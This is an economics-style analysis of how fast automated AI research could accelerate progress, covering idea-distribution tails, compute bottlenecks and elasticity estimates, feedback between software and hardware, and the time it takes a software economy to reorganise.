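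An r above 1 therefore requires an α below 1. The tail is then so thick that the distribution has no finite average, because rare, very large draws keep pulling the average up as the sample grows. Kortum excludes this case by assumption. That may be reasonable for a whole economy, but the r of 5 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips would require an α of 0.2.

If AI does all the research on fixed computation and the number of draws per year is proportional to A, a Pareto tail gives

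dA/dt = (c/α) × A^(2 − α)

where c is a constant. With an exponential tail, the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA × e^(−A)

In the exponential case, more AI researchers can't compensate for the growing rarity of better ideas. If A takes a month to go from 9 to 10, it takes almost 1,500 years to go from 10 to 20. If research effort stayed fixed at its level when A was 10, the second step would take nearly twice as long.

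The table compares several distributions. In the lognormal case, the logarithm of quality follows a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distribution of ideas | Best of 10,000 draws | Best of 1 million draws | Growth of A when AI makes the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.8 | slower than the logarithm of time |
| Exponential | 9.2 | 13.8 | roughly the logarithm of time |
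| Lognormal | 41 | 116 | slower than any power of time |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000 | in a straight line |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 10,000 | 1 million | exponential |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 100 million | 1 trillion | singular |

### Combining old ideas

Even with a thin tail, progress can be faster than this if the number of draws grows fast enough. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that, Weitzman argued, the ultimate limit to growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

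Jones combined this with Kortum's search model. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and 40 make about a trillion. If the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe has a quality of n × ln 2, which is 13.9 for 20 ingredients and 27.7 for 40. The best recipe's quality is proportional to n, so it grows exponentially if n does.

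This result still depends on the tail. When the number of ingredients grows exponentially, a Pareto tail makes quality grow faster than exponentially. If the tail is much thinner than exponential, as in the Gompertz distribution that demographers use for human lifespans, quality grows only linearly.

Patent data give some support to Jones's model, which combines thin tails with many recipes. It predicts a rising flow of patents, because each record is only a small improvement. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow, which fits the roughly 40,000 patents that US inventors received in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but in 2019 they received 186,000. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, though a separate count of breakthrough patents also grew more than 20-fold over about a century. These figures cover all of technology, so they are weak evidence about the tail for AI algorithms.

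Jones does not derive the speed at which researchers work through the ingredients. The model assumes that

dn/dt = aL^λ n^φ

where L is the number of researchers, a is a constant, and φ is positive if past work makes new ingredients easier to evaluate and negative if it makes them harder. When AI does the research, L is proportional to A and therefore to n, so growth is singular if λ + φ is above 1. This is the same threshold as in the standard model, with 1 − φ in place of β. Recombination explains how a thin tail can produce exponential growth, but r still depends on two parameters that someone has to estimate.

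The model also requires researchers to judge an enormous number of recipes, since adding a forty-first ingredient creates another 1.1 trillion. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations immediately, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. An AI with equally good judgement could do the same, but one that had to test every recipe would progress as slowly as in the exponential case.

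### The apple-picking model

Kortum's model, like the standard model, assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this assumption implausible for AI research.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, while AI agents pick faster but can reach only the lower ones. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is

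h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−by)

where x is spending on agents, y is spending on humans, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples.

Suppose agents can reach only half the apples but find them ten times as fast as humans do for the same money (a = 1, b = 0.1). After three units of spending, agents alone have picked 48 per cent of the apples and humans alone 26 per cent. After ten units, agents alone have reached their limit of 50 per cent, while humans alone have picked 63 per cent. A laboratory with both should spend its first 2.2 units on agents and the rest on humans.

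Agents therefore produce a jump in progress but no lasting acceleration. In this example, even unlimited spending on agents is worth only 6.9 units of human effort, and repeating the work adds nothing. More copies of the same agent don't help either, whereas in the standard model they would keep speeding up research. Progress jumps again when a new generation of agents can reach better results.

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples from early 2026 and before. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to existing settings. Together these cut training time by around 11 per cent. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, humans contributed a new optimiser called Muon that reduced training time by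 21 per cent, while two improvements found with AI saved about 1 per cent each.

From a loose reading of such evidence, they estimate that the agents of March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a given problem. AI's reach has grown since then. Later that year, Claude found an algorithm for 3SUM that human theorists had failed to find for decades, so it can hardly be called an easy discovery.

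In a second version of the model, the apples that agents pick help to build taller agents. Let f(h) be the density of apples at the agents' present height and k the extra height that the next generation gains from each additional apple. Without further human work, progress is self-sustaining if

k × f(h) > 1

If the product stays at 1.2, each generation gains 20 per cent more height than the last. If it stays at 0.8, all future gains add up to only five times the first. The product can also change with height, so agents might climb quickly through a dense part of the tree and then stall where apples are sparse. The model measures progress per generation, so calculating a speed also requires the length of a generation.

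Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts" in their later work on recursive self-improvement. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need a thousand times less computation, the total falls by just under half. A spurt also ends when an algorithm approaches a natural limit. A program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

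Tadepalli objects that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant. If computation is scarce, agents may leave many apples within their reach unpicked, and agents that need less computation would then pick more of them. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to become able to do more research tasks and need less computation for those it can already do. The slower of these two kinds of progress determines whether growth accelerates.

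### The part of the tail nobody has seen

The extreme-value theorem is exact, but using it to predict research requires knowing the distribution of idea quality beyond the best idea found so far. Past draws contain little information about that tail. For example, after 10,000 draws, researchers have probably seen nothing as good as a one-in-a-million idea.

If quality is lognormally distributed, early draws can be a misleading guide to later returns. When the logarithm of quality has a standard deviation of 5, r is 1.26 after 10,000 draws, 1.01 after a million and 0.81 after a billion. Growth would slow because r would fall below the threshold for singular growth. Someone who measured r at the start and assumed a Pareto tail would wrongly predict singular growth.

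The number of draws may not rise with A either, because testing an idea takes computation. If each test needs a fixed amount, the same computers make the same number of draws every year, however efficient AI becomes. With a Pareto tail, A then grows as the power 1/α of time, and even an α of 0.5 gives no self-sustaining acceleration. (The next section examines how far AI can economise on experiments.)

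### Better researchers and better draws

Capable researchers may also draw from a better distribution. Kortum suggested letting past successes shift the distribution but left this for later work. A simple version shows how much it could matter. Suppose the tail is Pareto and each doubling of A multiplies the quality of every future draw by 2^s. Then

r = 1 / (α(1 − s))

If α is 2 and the distribution is fixed, r is 0.5. If each doubling of A also makes every draw 41 per cent better, s is 0.5 and r reaches the threshold of 1. If it makes every draw 52 per cent better, r is 1.25. A modest improvement in judgement could therefore make up for a fairly thin tail, but nobody has measured s for AI researchers.

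Automation might instead make the draws worse. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how different the ideas they combine should be. More distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms at first attempt more distant combinations, then retreat to safer ones, and under full automation the chosen distance falls to zero. The last result follows almost directly from an assumption. AI's power to help with a combination includes the factor

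q^κ × (1 − q)^(1 − κ)

where q is the share of research tasks that AI performs and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. This factor is greatest when q equals κ and is zero when q is 1, so AI without humans is useless by construction. Bazzichi and colleagues justify the formula by arguing that AI tends to search where data are plentiful and gives different firms similar suggestions. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither implies that fully automated research would find nothing new.

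Some evidence suggests that the pool of ideas depends on who is searching. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and counted each distinct noun in regular use as an idea. The number of active ideas rose after the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017. It later fell below its ceiling both times, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. After 2017, attention also became more concentrated on a few topics, and more than half of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that a successful method can use up the variety from which its successor would have come. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and a field that uses fewer of them may still be progressing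 faster.

Jones's theorem assumes independent draws, but copies of one AI model could be even more alike than researchers who follow the same fashion. If 1,000 copies propose the same ten ideas, they make only ten draws. This duplication does more harm when the tail is thicker, which means a lower α. With α at 2, the copies' best idea is typically a tenth as good as the best of 1,000 independent ones. With α at 0.5, where independent draws would give singular growth, it is typically one ten-thousandth as good.

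## Compute bottlenecks and feedback through other industries

Even if every AI researcher has a different idea, those ideas still have to be tested, and most tests use computation. Forethought's simulation combined labour and computation as L^α C^(1 − α), a formula in which enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computation. If labour is a poorer substitute for computation than in this formula, a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum speed for research.

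### The ceiling on research effort

Economists often describe how inputs combine with a *constant-elasticity* production function. For research labour L and computation for experiments C, it gives a research effort of

E = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on computation. The parameter ρ determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the function turns into the formula in Forethought's simulation. Below zero, a shortage of either input limits output however much there is of the other.

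Let both inputs start at 1, and let AI labour grow without limit while computation stays fixed. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so only the computation term remains:

E → a^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), as in the table.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
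| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

This would be a true upper bound on speed if anyone knew the right function and the right ρ. It holds for any amount of labour, so more or faster AI researchers could not exceed it. If research effort translated directly into progress, the 700-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2026 would take at least 15 months with ρ at −0.4 and at least 11 weeks with ρ at −0.2.

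Progress would probably be slower than that. In Jones's equation, progress rises with E^λ because researchers duplicate one another's work, and a λ of 0.6 lowers the two ceilings from 5.7 and 32 to 2.8 and 8. Ideas also get harder to find, so growth with fixed computation would eventually slow.

The weight on computation, a, matters as much as ρ. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computation accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading laboratories. If a is two thirds instead of one half, the ceilings fall from 5.7 and 32 to 2.8 and 7.6, even before accounting for duplication.

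The same change matters when ρ is zero and there is no ceiling. Forethought's median value for r, the returns to research, was 1.2 with equal weights. Giving labour a weight of one third lowers it to 0.8, below the threshold for acceleration. Ho and Whitfill made this adjustment to their own estimates of r, and all the estimates fell below 1.

### Four laboratories and two answers

The value of −0.4 comes from US manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7 there, and argues that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. But an AI laboratory may be able to replace computation with labour more easily than a factory can replace machines.

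In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research itself from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of labour and computation for its research. Under that assumption, if the price of computation halves relative to wages, a laboratory will use 2^σ times as much computation per employee.

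The estimate of σ based on raw computation was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour could easily replace computation, there would be no ceiling, and growth would be explosive whenever r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu also tried counting *near-frontier experiments*, since larger models may need larger experiments. They divided research computation by the computation used to train the laboratory's models, and estimated a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

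An invented example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, training runs become 100 times larger, and a laboratory uses 50 times as much research computation per employee. The changes in the price and use of computation imply a σ of 1.7. But a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs half as many per employee, which implies a σ of 0.3.

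Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

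They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but one crosses the threshold. When they calculated the price of computation differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's research effort. That ceiling would hardly limit the early part of a takeoff, but it would rule out singular growth unless ideas got easier to find.

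One argument favours the second version. If raw computation were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ about the same, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This drop could also happen if both versions are wrong.

### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust ceilings based on economic estimates of ρ. The studies behind these estimates typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of more intelligent or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways to use the more plentiful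 input. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their work within weeks.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausible. With unlimited labour, a laboratory could design each experiment better, run it on a smaller scale, stop it early if it was failing and optimise every piece of code. He doubts that the combined speedup would be less than tenfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own judgement, and accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

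Davidson adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a fixed level of capability. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, just as it does without a bottleneck.

This reply fails if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory learns only from experiments that use at least 1 per cent as much computation as its main training run. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the training run more efficient, so the laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well results from small models apply to large ones.

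Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If such experiments had been a hard bottleneck, progress should have slowed. The fact that it did not is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

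Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI put more weight on the historical link between software and hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the two have improved at similar, rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. In AI, both experimental computation and software efficiency were growing three- to fourfold a year in early 2025. A hard bottleneck could produce this pattern. In the standard model, efficiency would then grow r times as fast as computation, so the rates would match if r were 1. But Epoch AI accepts that the match does not show how far labour could replace computation, and rapid growth in the number of researchers could also explain it.

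Davidson gives most weight to the objection that AI can improve in several ways, some of which, such as better scaffolds, may not need large experiments. A shortage of computation would prevent an explosion only if it held back all of them. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year despite any bottleneck. The value of ρ within this range matters little at first, but it makes a threefold difference with 1,000 times as much labour and a 40-fold difference with a million times as much.

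### Tasks that AI cannot do

People's time can be the scarce input too. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the maximum speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does its part instantly but people still have to do a tenth of the work, the whole job is at most ten times as fast, or five times as fast if they have to do a fifth. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. *AI's most important number has never been measured* objects that published estimates of the share of work people must do come from studies of how people spend their time now, not of how much they will have to keep doing.

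Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. Tadepalli allows for some substitution between tasks. If AI can do a share m of them, research effort can be at most

(1 − m)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would achieve without AI, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at zero, this is Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and people doing the last tenth of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times instead of ten.

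The limit also rises as AI learns to do more. Tadepalli estimates how quickly using METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work that only humans can do, which raises the limit about tenfold.

For growth to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both this limit and the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of computation can supply. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the limit and 1.07 for AI labour. Both figures were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, and AI labour grew more slowly than the limit in 80 per cent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The model covers the computation needed to run AI researchers but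 not the computation needed for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would make an explosion harder.

### Data as a scarce input

Cunningham and colleagues list data as one possible bottleneck. How much a shortage of data slows progress depends on how data and algorithms combine. Suppose half of current progress comes from better data, which keep arriving at the same rate, while AI makes work on algorithms 100 times as fast. If the two kinds of progress simply add up, total progress is about 50 times as fast. If every new algorithm needs new data to be useful, total progress is no faster than before.

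Data probably limits progress more in some areas than in others, since computers can generate programming problems much faster than anyone can gather facts about users or materials. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments to find out how much past software progress came from data. If most of it did, they would consider a software-only explosion less likely.

### Algorithms that need larger computers

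Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may depend on growth in computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure what each contributed. Together, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed from published research, added less than another tenfold, leaving a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

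Much of the gap came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One replaced LSTMs, an older type of network for text, with transformers. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about sixfold with 10^15 training operations and 28-fold with 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 transformer.

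Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in computation, without any new discovery. Estimates of r that credit researchers with the full gain are therefore too high for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, where a new algorithm provides only the advantage it has at the current scale.

Scale can also make good algorithms harder to find. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computation to discover and validate. But the transformer was already six times better than the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in about a second. Researchers who compared the two at several small scales could have seen the advantage growing. An algorithm that is worse than its rivals at every small scale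 would be much harder to recognise.

### Letting the scarce inputs grow

All these ceilings assume that some input stays fixed. When the supply of computation grows, the ceiling it imposes rises in proportion. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022. If research computation grew at that rate and ρ were −0.4, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 times the initial effort to 21 times after one year and 76 times after two.

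AI could speed up this growth by helping to design and make chips, or by raising the income that pays for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) models these wider feedback loops. In the model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research in every sector.

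A matrix can represent the links between sectors. Each entry is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one sector eventually improves when another improves by 1 per cent, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The table gives invented values for a model with only software and hardware.

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
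| Improvement in hardware | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Neither software nor hardware would accelerate alone, because a 1 per cent improvement leads to only another 0.8 per cent in software, or 0.6 per cent in hardware. But suppose software improves by 1 per cent and hardware by 0.65 per cent. The next improvement in software is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 1.06 per cent, and the next in hardware is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.69 per cent. Both are about 6 per cent larger than before, so the improvements grow with every pass through the loop.

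That growth factor, 1.06, is the largest *eigenvalue* of the matrix. Growth becomes explosive when the largest eigenvalue is above 1. For two sectors that would each fizzle out alone, with elasticities of p and q on their own improvements and u and v on each other's, this happens when

u × v > (1 − p)(1 − q)

Here the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.08. If each link between the sectors were half as strong, the left side would be 0.03, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.9, and growth would slow.

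An r below 1 for software therefore does not rule out explosive growth in the wider economy. Epoch AI similarly notes that the conditions for explosive growth are much stricter for software alone than for software and hardware combined.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. The simulation is more useful as evidence that small links between sectors can matter than as a forecast of when growth would explode.

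### Why the wider loops are slower

Software can improve itself in an existing data centre, but hardware improves only after people or machines design, manufacture and install new chips. Suppose the software in the example adjusts immediately to any change in hardware. A 1 per cent improvement in hardware then improves software by 2 per cent in total, because software also builds on its own gains (0.4 + 0.32 + 0.256 and so on). Together, the software and hardware gains improve the next generation of hardware by 1.2 per cent (0.3 × 2 + 0.6).

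Improvements therefore grow by 20 per cent with each generation of hardware and double after about four generations. If a generation takes two years, doubling takes nearly eight years, even though software responds instantly. If AI cut each generation to two months, doubling would take about eight months, but this cut would require much faster manufacturing as well as faster design.

Hardware would change little during a rapid burst of software progress. Even if a laboratory's computing power grew 3.7-fold a year, it would rise by only about 11 per cent in a month. A loop that doubled software efficiency every month would therefore soon reach any limit set by computing power, and new chips would raise that limit only slowly.

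The loop through economic output involves still more industries. Epoch AI argues that AI can greatly speed up chip supply only if companies use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably also in the industries that provide the chain's materials and equipment. It also expects most of AI's effect on growth to come from work outside research and development, because it estimates that R&D produced only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth since 1988. By its estimate, such broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, but many firms would first have to change how they work and rebuild their software.

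## How fast a software economy can be reorganised

A *software economy* consists of many specialised programs and AI agents that use, replace and pay for one another's services. When someone invents a better component, such as a faster database, most of the gain comes only after the surrounding programs change to use it well. If such changes always took years, they would limit how fast AI could improve anything built from many parts.

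### Trade between programs or one project

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running software as a market, an approach they called *agoric* after the Greek word for a marketplace. Each program keeps its inner workings private and charges other programs for its services. In a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), programs bid for processor time at auction and negotiate over storage. A better sorting program could then win customers by charging less or running faster, without a central planner knowing that it exists.

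Twenty years later, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether the gains from AI would spread through trade of this kind or build up inside one project. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that help improve one another, and keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

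The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

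Hanson had made a similar point in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which argues that futurists neglect how much people depend on distant specialists. In a 2006 email about *Two draft papers*, he applied it to self-improving AI. He argued that ideas move far more easily within one person's head than between people, yet most innovation still comes from ideas that many people share. So an isolated AI would need an enormous advantage in sharing knowledge internally.

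Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools left his team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI could redesign itself. Hanson answered that the ability to redesign itself would not give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes.

Copies of one AI model weaken Hanson's comparison, because they start with everything the model learned in training and can exchange long documents in seconds. A laboratory running thousands of copies is therefore more like a community than a single mind, though the copies may all overlook the same things. The laboratory still buys chips and tools from other firms, and its rivals may copy its ideas.

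The dispute matters for takeoff speed because improvement that depends on trade among thousands of firms has to wait for many of them to adapt. If one laboratory can make most of the improvements itself, only its own delays slow self-improvement, even if the rest of the economy lags far behind.

### Finding a better arrangement

A new component can change what every other program should buy, sell or produce. Economists traditionally imagine an auctioneer who collects everyone's demands and adjusts prices until supply equals demand for every good. *The Complexity of Exchange* (Axtell, 2005) reviews results on how many steps it takes to find these prices. In general, the number of steps grows faster than any power of the size of the market, so Axtell thinks the auctioneer is an implausible picture of a real economy.

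Axtell compares this with decentralised exchange, in which small groups of agents meet, trade if they all gain, and move on. When agents trade in pairs, the number of trades needed grows only as

A × N²

where A is the number of agents and N the number of goods. The process stops when nobody can gain without someone else losing.

With 1,000 agents and 100 goods, this comes to about 10 million trades, leaving out a constant factor. If 500 pairs trade at once, they need 20,000 rounds. Programs that took a millisecond per round would finish in 20 seconds, while people who traded once a day would need 55 years. Adding agents does not lengthen the process if they can all trade at the same time.

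Decentralised exchange is faster partly because it solves an easier problem. It allows the same good to sell at different prices, some agents to end up richer because of whom they met first, and some groups to do worse than if they had traded only among themselves. Axtell's result is therefore a lower bound on how fast an economy can reorganise. The difficulty of the auctioneer's calculation would be an upper bound only if the economy had to solve that exact problem. *The Complexity of Coordination* similarly reports that simple agents on a network can reach an equilibrium in reasonable time, although calculating such equilibria is hard in the worst case.

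But Axtell's result is about exchanging existing goods, while software components often have to change together. Suppose three programs with different owners share a data format. Each owner would gain 5 if all three programs switched to a better format, but would lose 2 if their program switched without both of the others. No two owners will agree to switch, so trading in pairs would never replace the old format. A single owner could switch all three at once, which favours Yudkowsky's side of the debate, but someone could also sell a converter between the two formats, which favours Hanson's.

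### Communicating what fits together

The three programs could reach agreement by telling one another what each arrangement is worth to them. With many components, this can take an impossible amount of communication. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, consider L indivisible items that two agents must divide between them. Each agent knows privately what every combination is worth to it. Any procedure that always finds the most valuable division must also reveal a price for each of the

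2^L − 1

possible bundles.

Someone has to check that a division of items among agents is the best one. In Segal's account, the procedure has to offer each agent a set of alternatives it could afford at given prices, and the agent has to confirm that it prefers its own share. If an item's value depends on which other items come with it, a separate price for each item may not be enough.

Thirty items can form about a billion bundles, so agents exchanging a billion prices a second would need one second. They would need 37 years for 60 items and about 40 trillion years for 100. Greater intelligence does not help, because the other agent has the missing information.

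Accepting an approximate answer does not always help either. Giving every item to whichever agent values the whole set more always achieves at least half the maximum value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than half takes communication that grows exponentially with L. Finding the exact optimum takes exponential communication even if each item adds less value the more items an agent already has.

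These are true upper bounds on how fast any procedure can find a guaranteed optimum, but we can infer little from them about how fast a software economy can improve. A firm needs only an improvement, not the optimum, as with NP-hard problems. The values are also much simpler in practice than in the worst case. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, 100 prices are enough for 100 items.

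The bounds also depend on information being private. If a single project has full information about what every component does and what every combination is worth, no communication is needed, although the calculation may still be hard. If AI agents belong to different firms and have reasons to hide their information, the communication problem remains.

### Changing over

Even when everyone knows which arrangement is better, it takes time and money to adopt it. In the standard model of *adjustment costs*, x is the gap between the present arrangement and the best one. A gap of x loses ax²/2 a week, and closing it at speed v costs cv²/2 a week, so changing twice as fast costs four times as much per week. If the firm gives future costs the same weight as present ones, the cheapest plan is

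dx/dt = −κx, with κ = √(a/c)

The gap then shrinks by half in a fixed time:

half-life = ln 2 / κ

If κ is 0.1 per week, half the gap remains after seven weeks and a tenth of it after 23 weeks. The half-life is proportional to the square root of the cost of change, c, so cutting c by a factor of 100 makes the half-life only ten times shorter.

This kind of lag need not slow growth. Suppose the efficiency of the best available software doubles every month, and firms close half of the gap, measured in doublings, every month. The best software ends up about 2.7 times as efficient as the software in use, but the efficiency of both doubles every month. The lag does slow improvement when the people and agents who produce the next advance rely on the software already in use, because the changeover then adds to the time between generations.

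Some delays do not depend on spending. In 1982 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a model of the business cycle around *time-to-build*, the delay of several quarters between starting construction of a factory and getting any output from it. Software has a similar delay when one part must pass its tests before work on the next can start.

Suppose there are twelve layers of software, from the operating system up to the applications, with 100 components in each. One agent can rebuild and test a component in two weeks, but work on a layer can't begin until the layer below has passed its tests. The table shows how long the whole job takes, and how that changes if rebuilding and testing a component takes one day in total (second column) or if layers don't have to wait for each other.

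| Agents | Two weeks per layer | One day per layer | Two weeks, all layers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 years | 3.3 years | 46 years |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 120 days | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 24 weeks | 12 days | 24 weeks |
| 1,200 or more | 24 weeks | 12 days | 2 weeks |

With 100 agents, every component in a layer already has its own agent. As long as the layers have to be built one after another, the job takes 24 weeks whether there are 100 agents or a million. Faster tests cut this to 12 days. If engineers instead remove the dependence between layers, for example by specifying in advance how the layers will communicate, the 24 weeks fall to two, provided there are enough agents.

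In general, a job takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. This upper bound on speed holds however many agents work on the job and however intelligent they are, unless they can shorten the steps or the chain.

### The work that makes a new component useful

A new technology often brings little benefit until firms have built the things that go with it, such as new procedures, skills and supporting software. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Economic statistics count the workers who build these complements but largely miss what they build, so measured productivity first falls and then rises. A simple version is

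measured productivity = (1 − i) × (1 + g)

where i is the share of effort that goes into uncounted investment and g is the gain from earlier investment.

Suppose a firm assigns a tenth of its staff to redesign its procedures for two years, after which it produces 20 per cent more than before with the same staff. Its measured productivity falls from 100 to 90 for two years and then rises to 120. Someone who looked only at the first two years would conclude that the technology had made the firm less productive. The J-curve shows why early data can mislead, but it doesn't bound the speed of reorganisation, because the equation does not determine how long the dip lasts.

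The best-known historical case is the electric motor. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many factories used a large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. Most of the gain came later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s.

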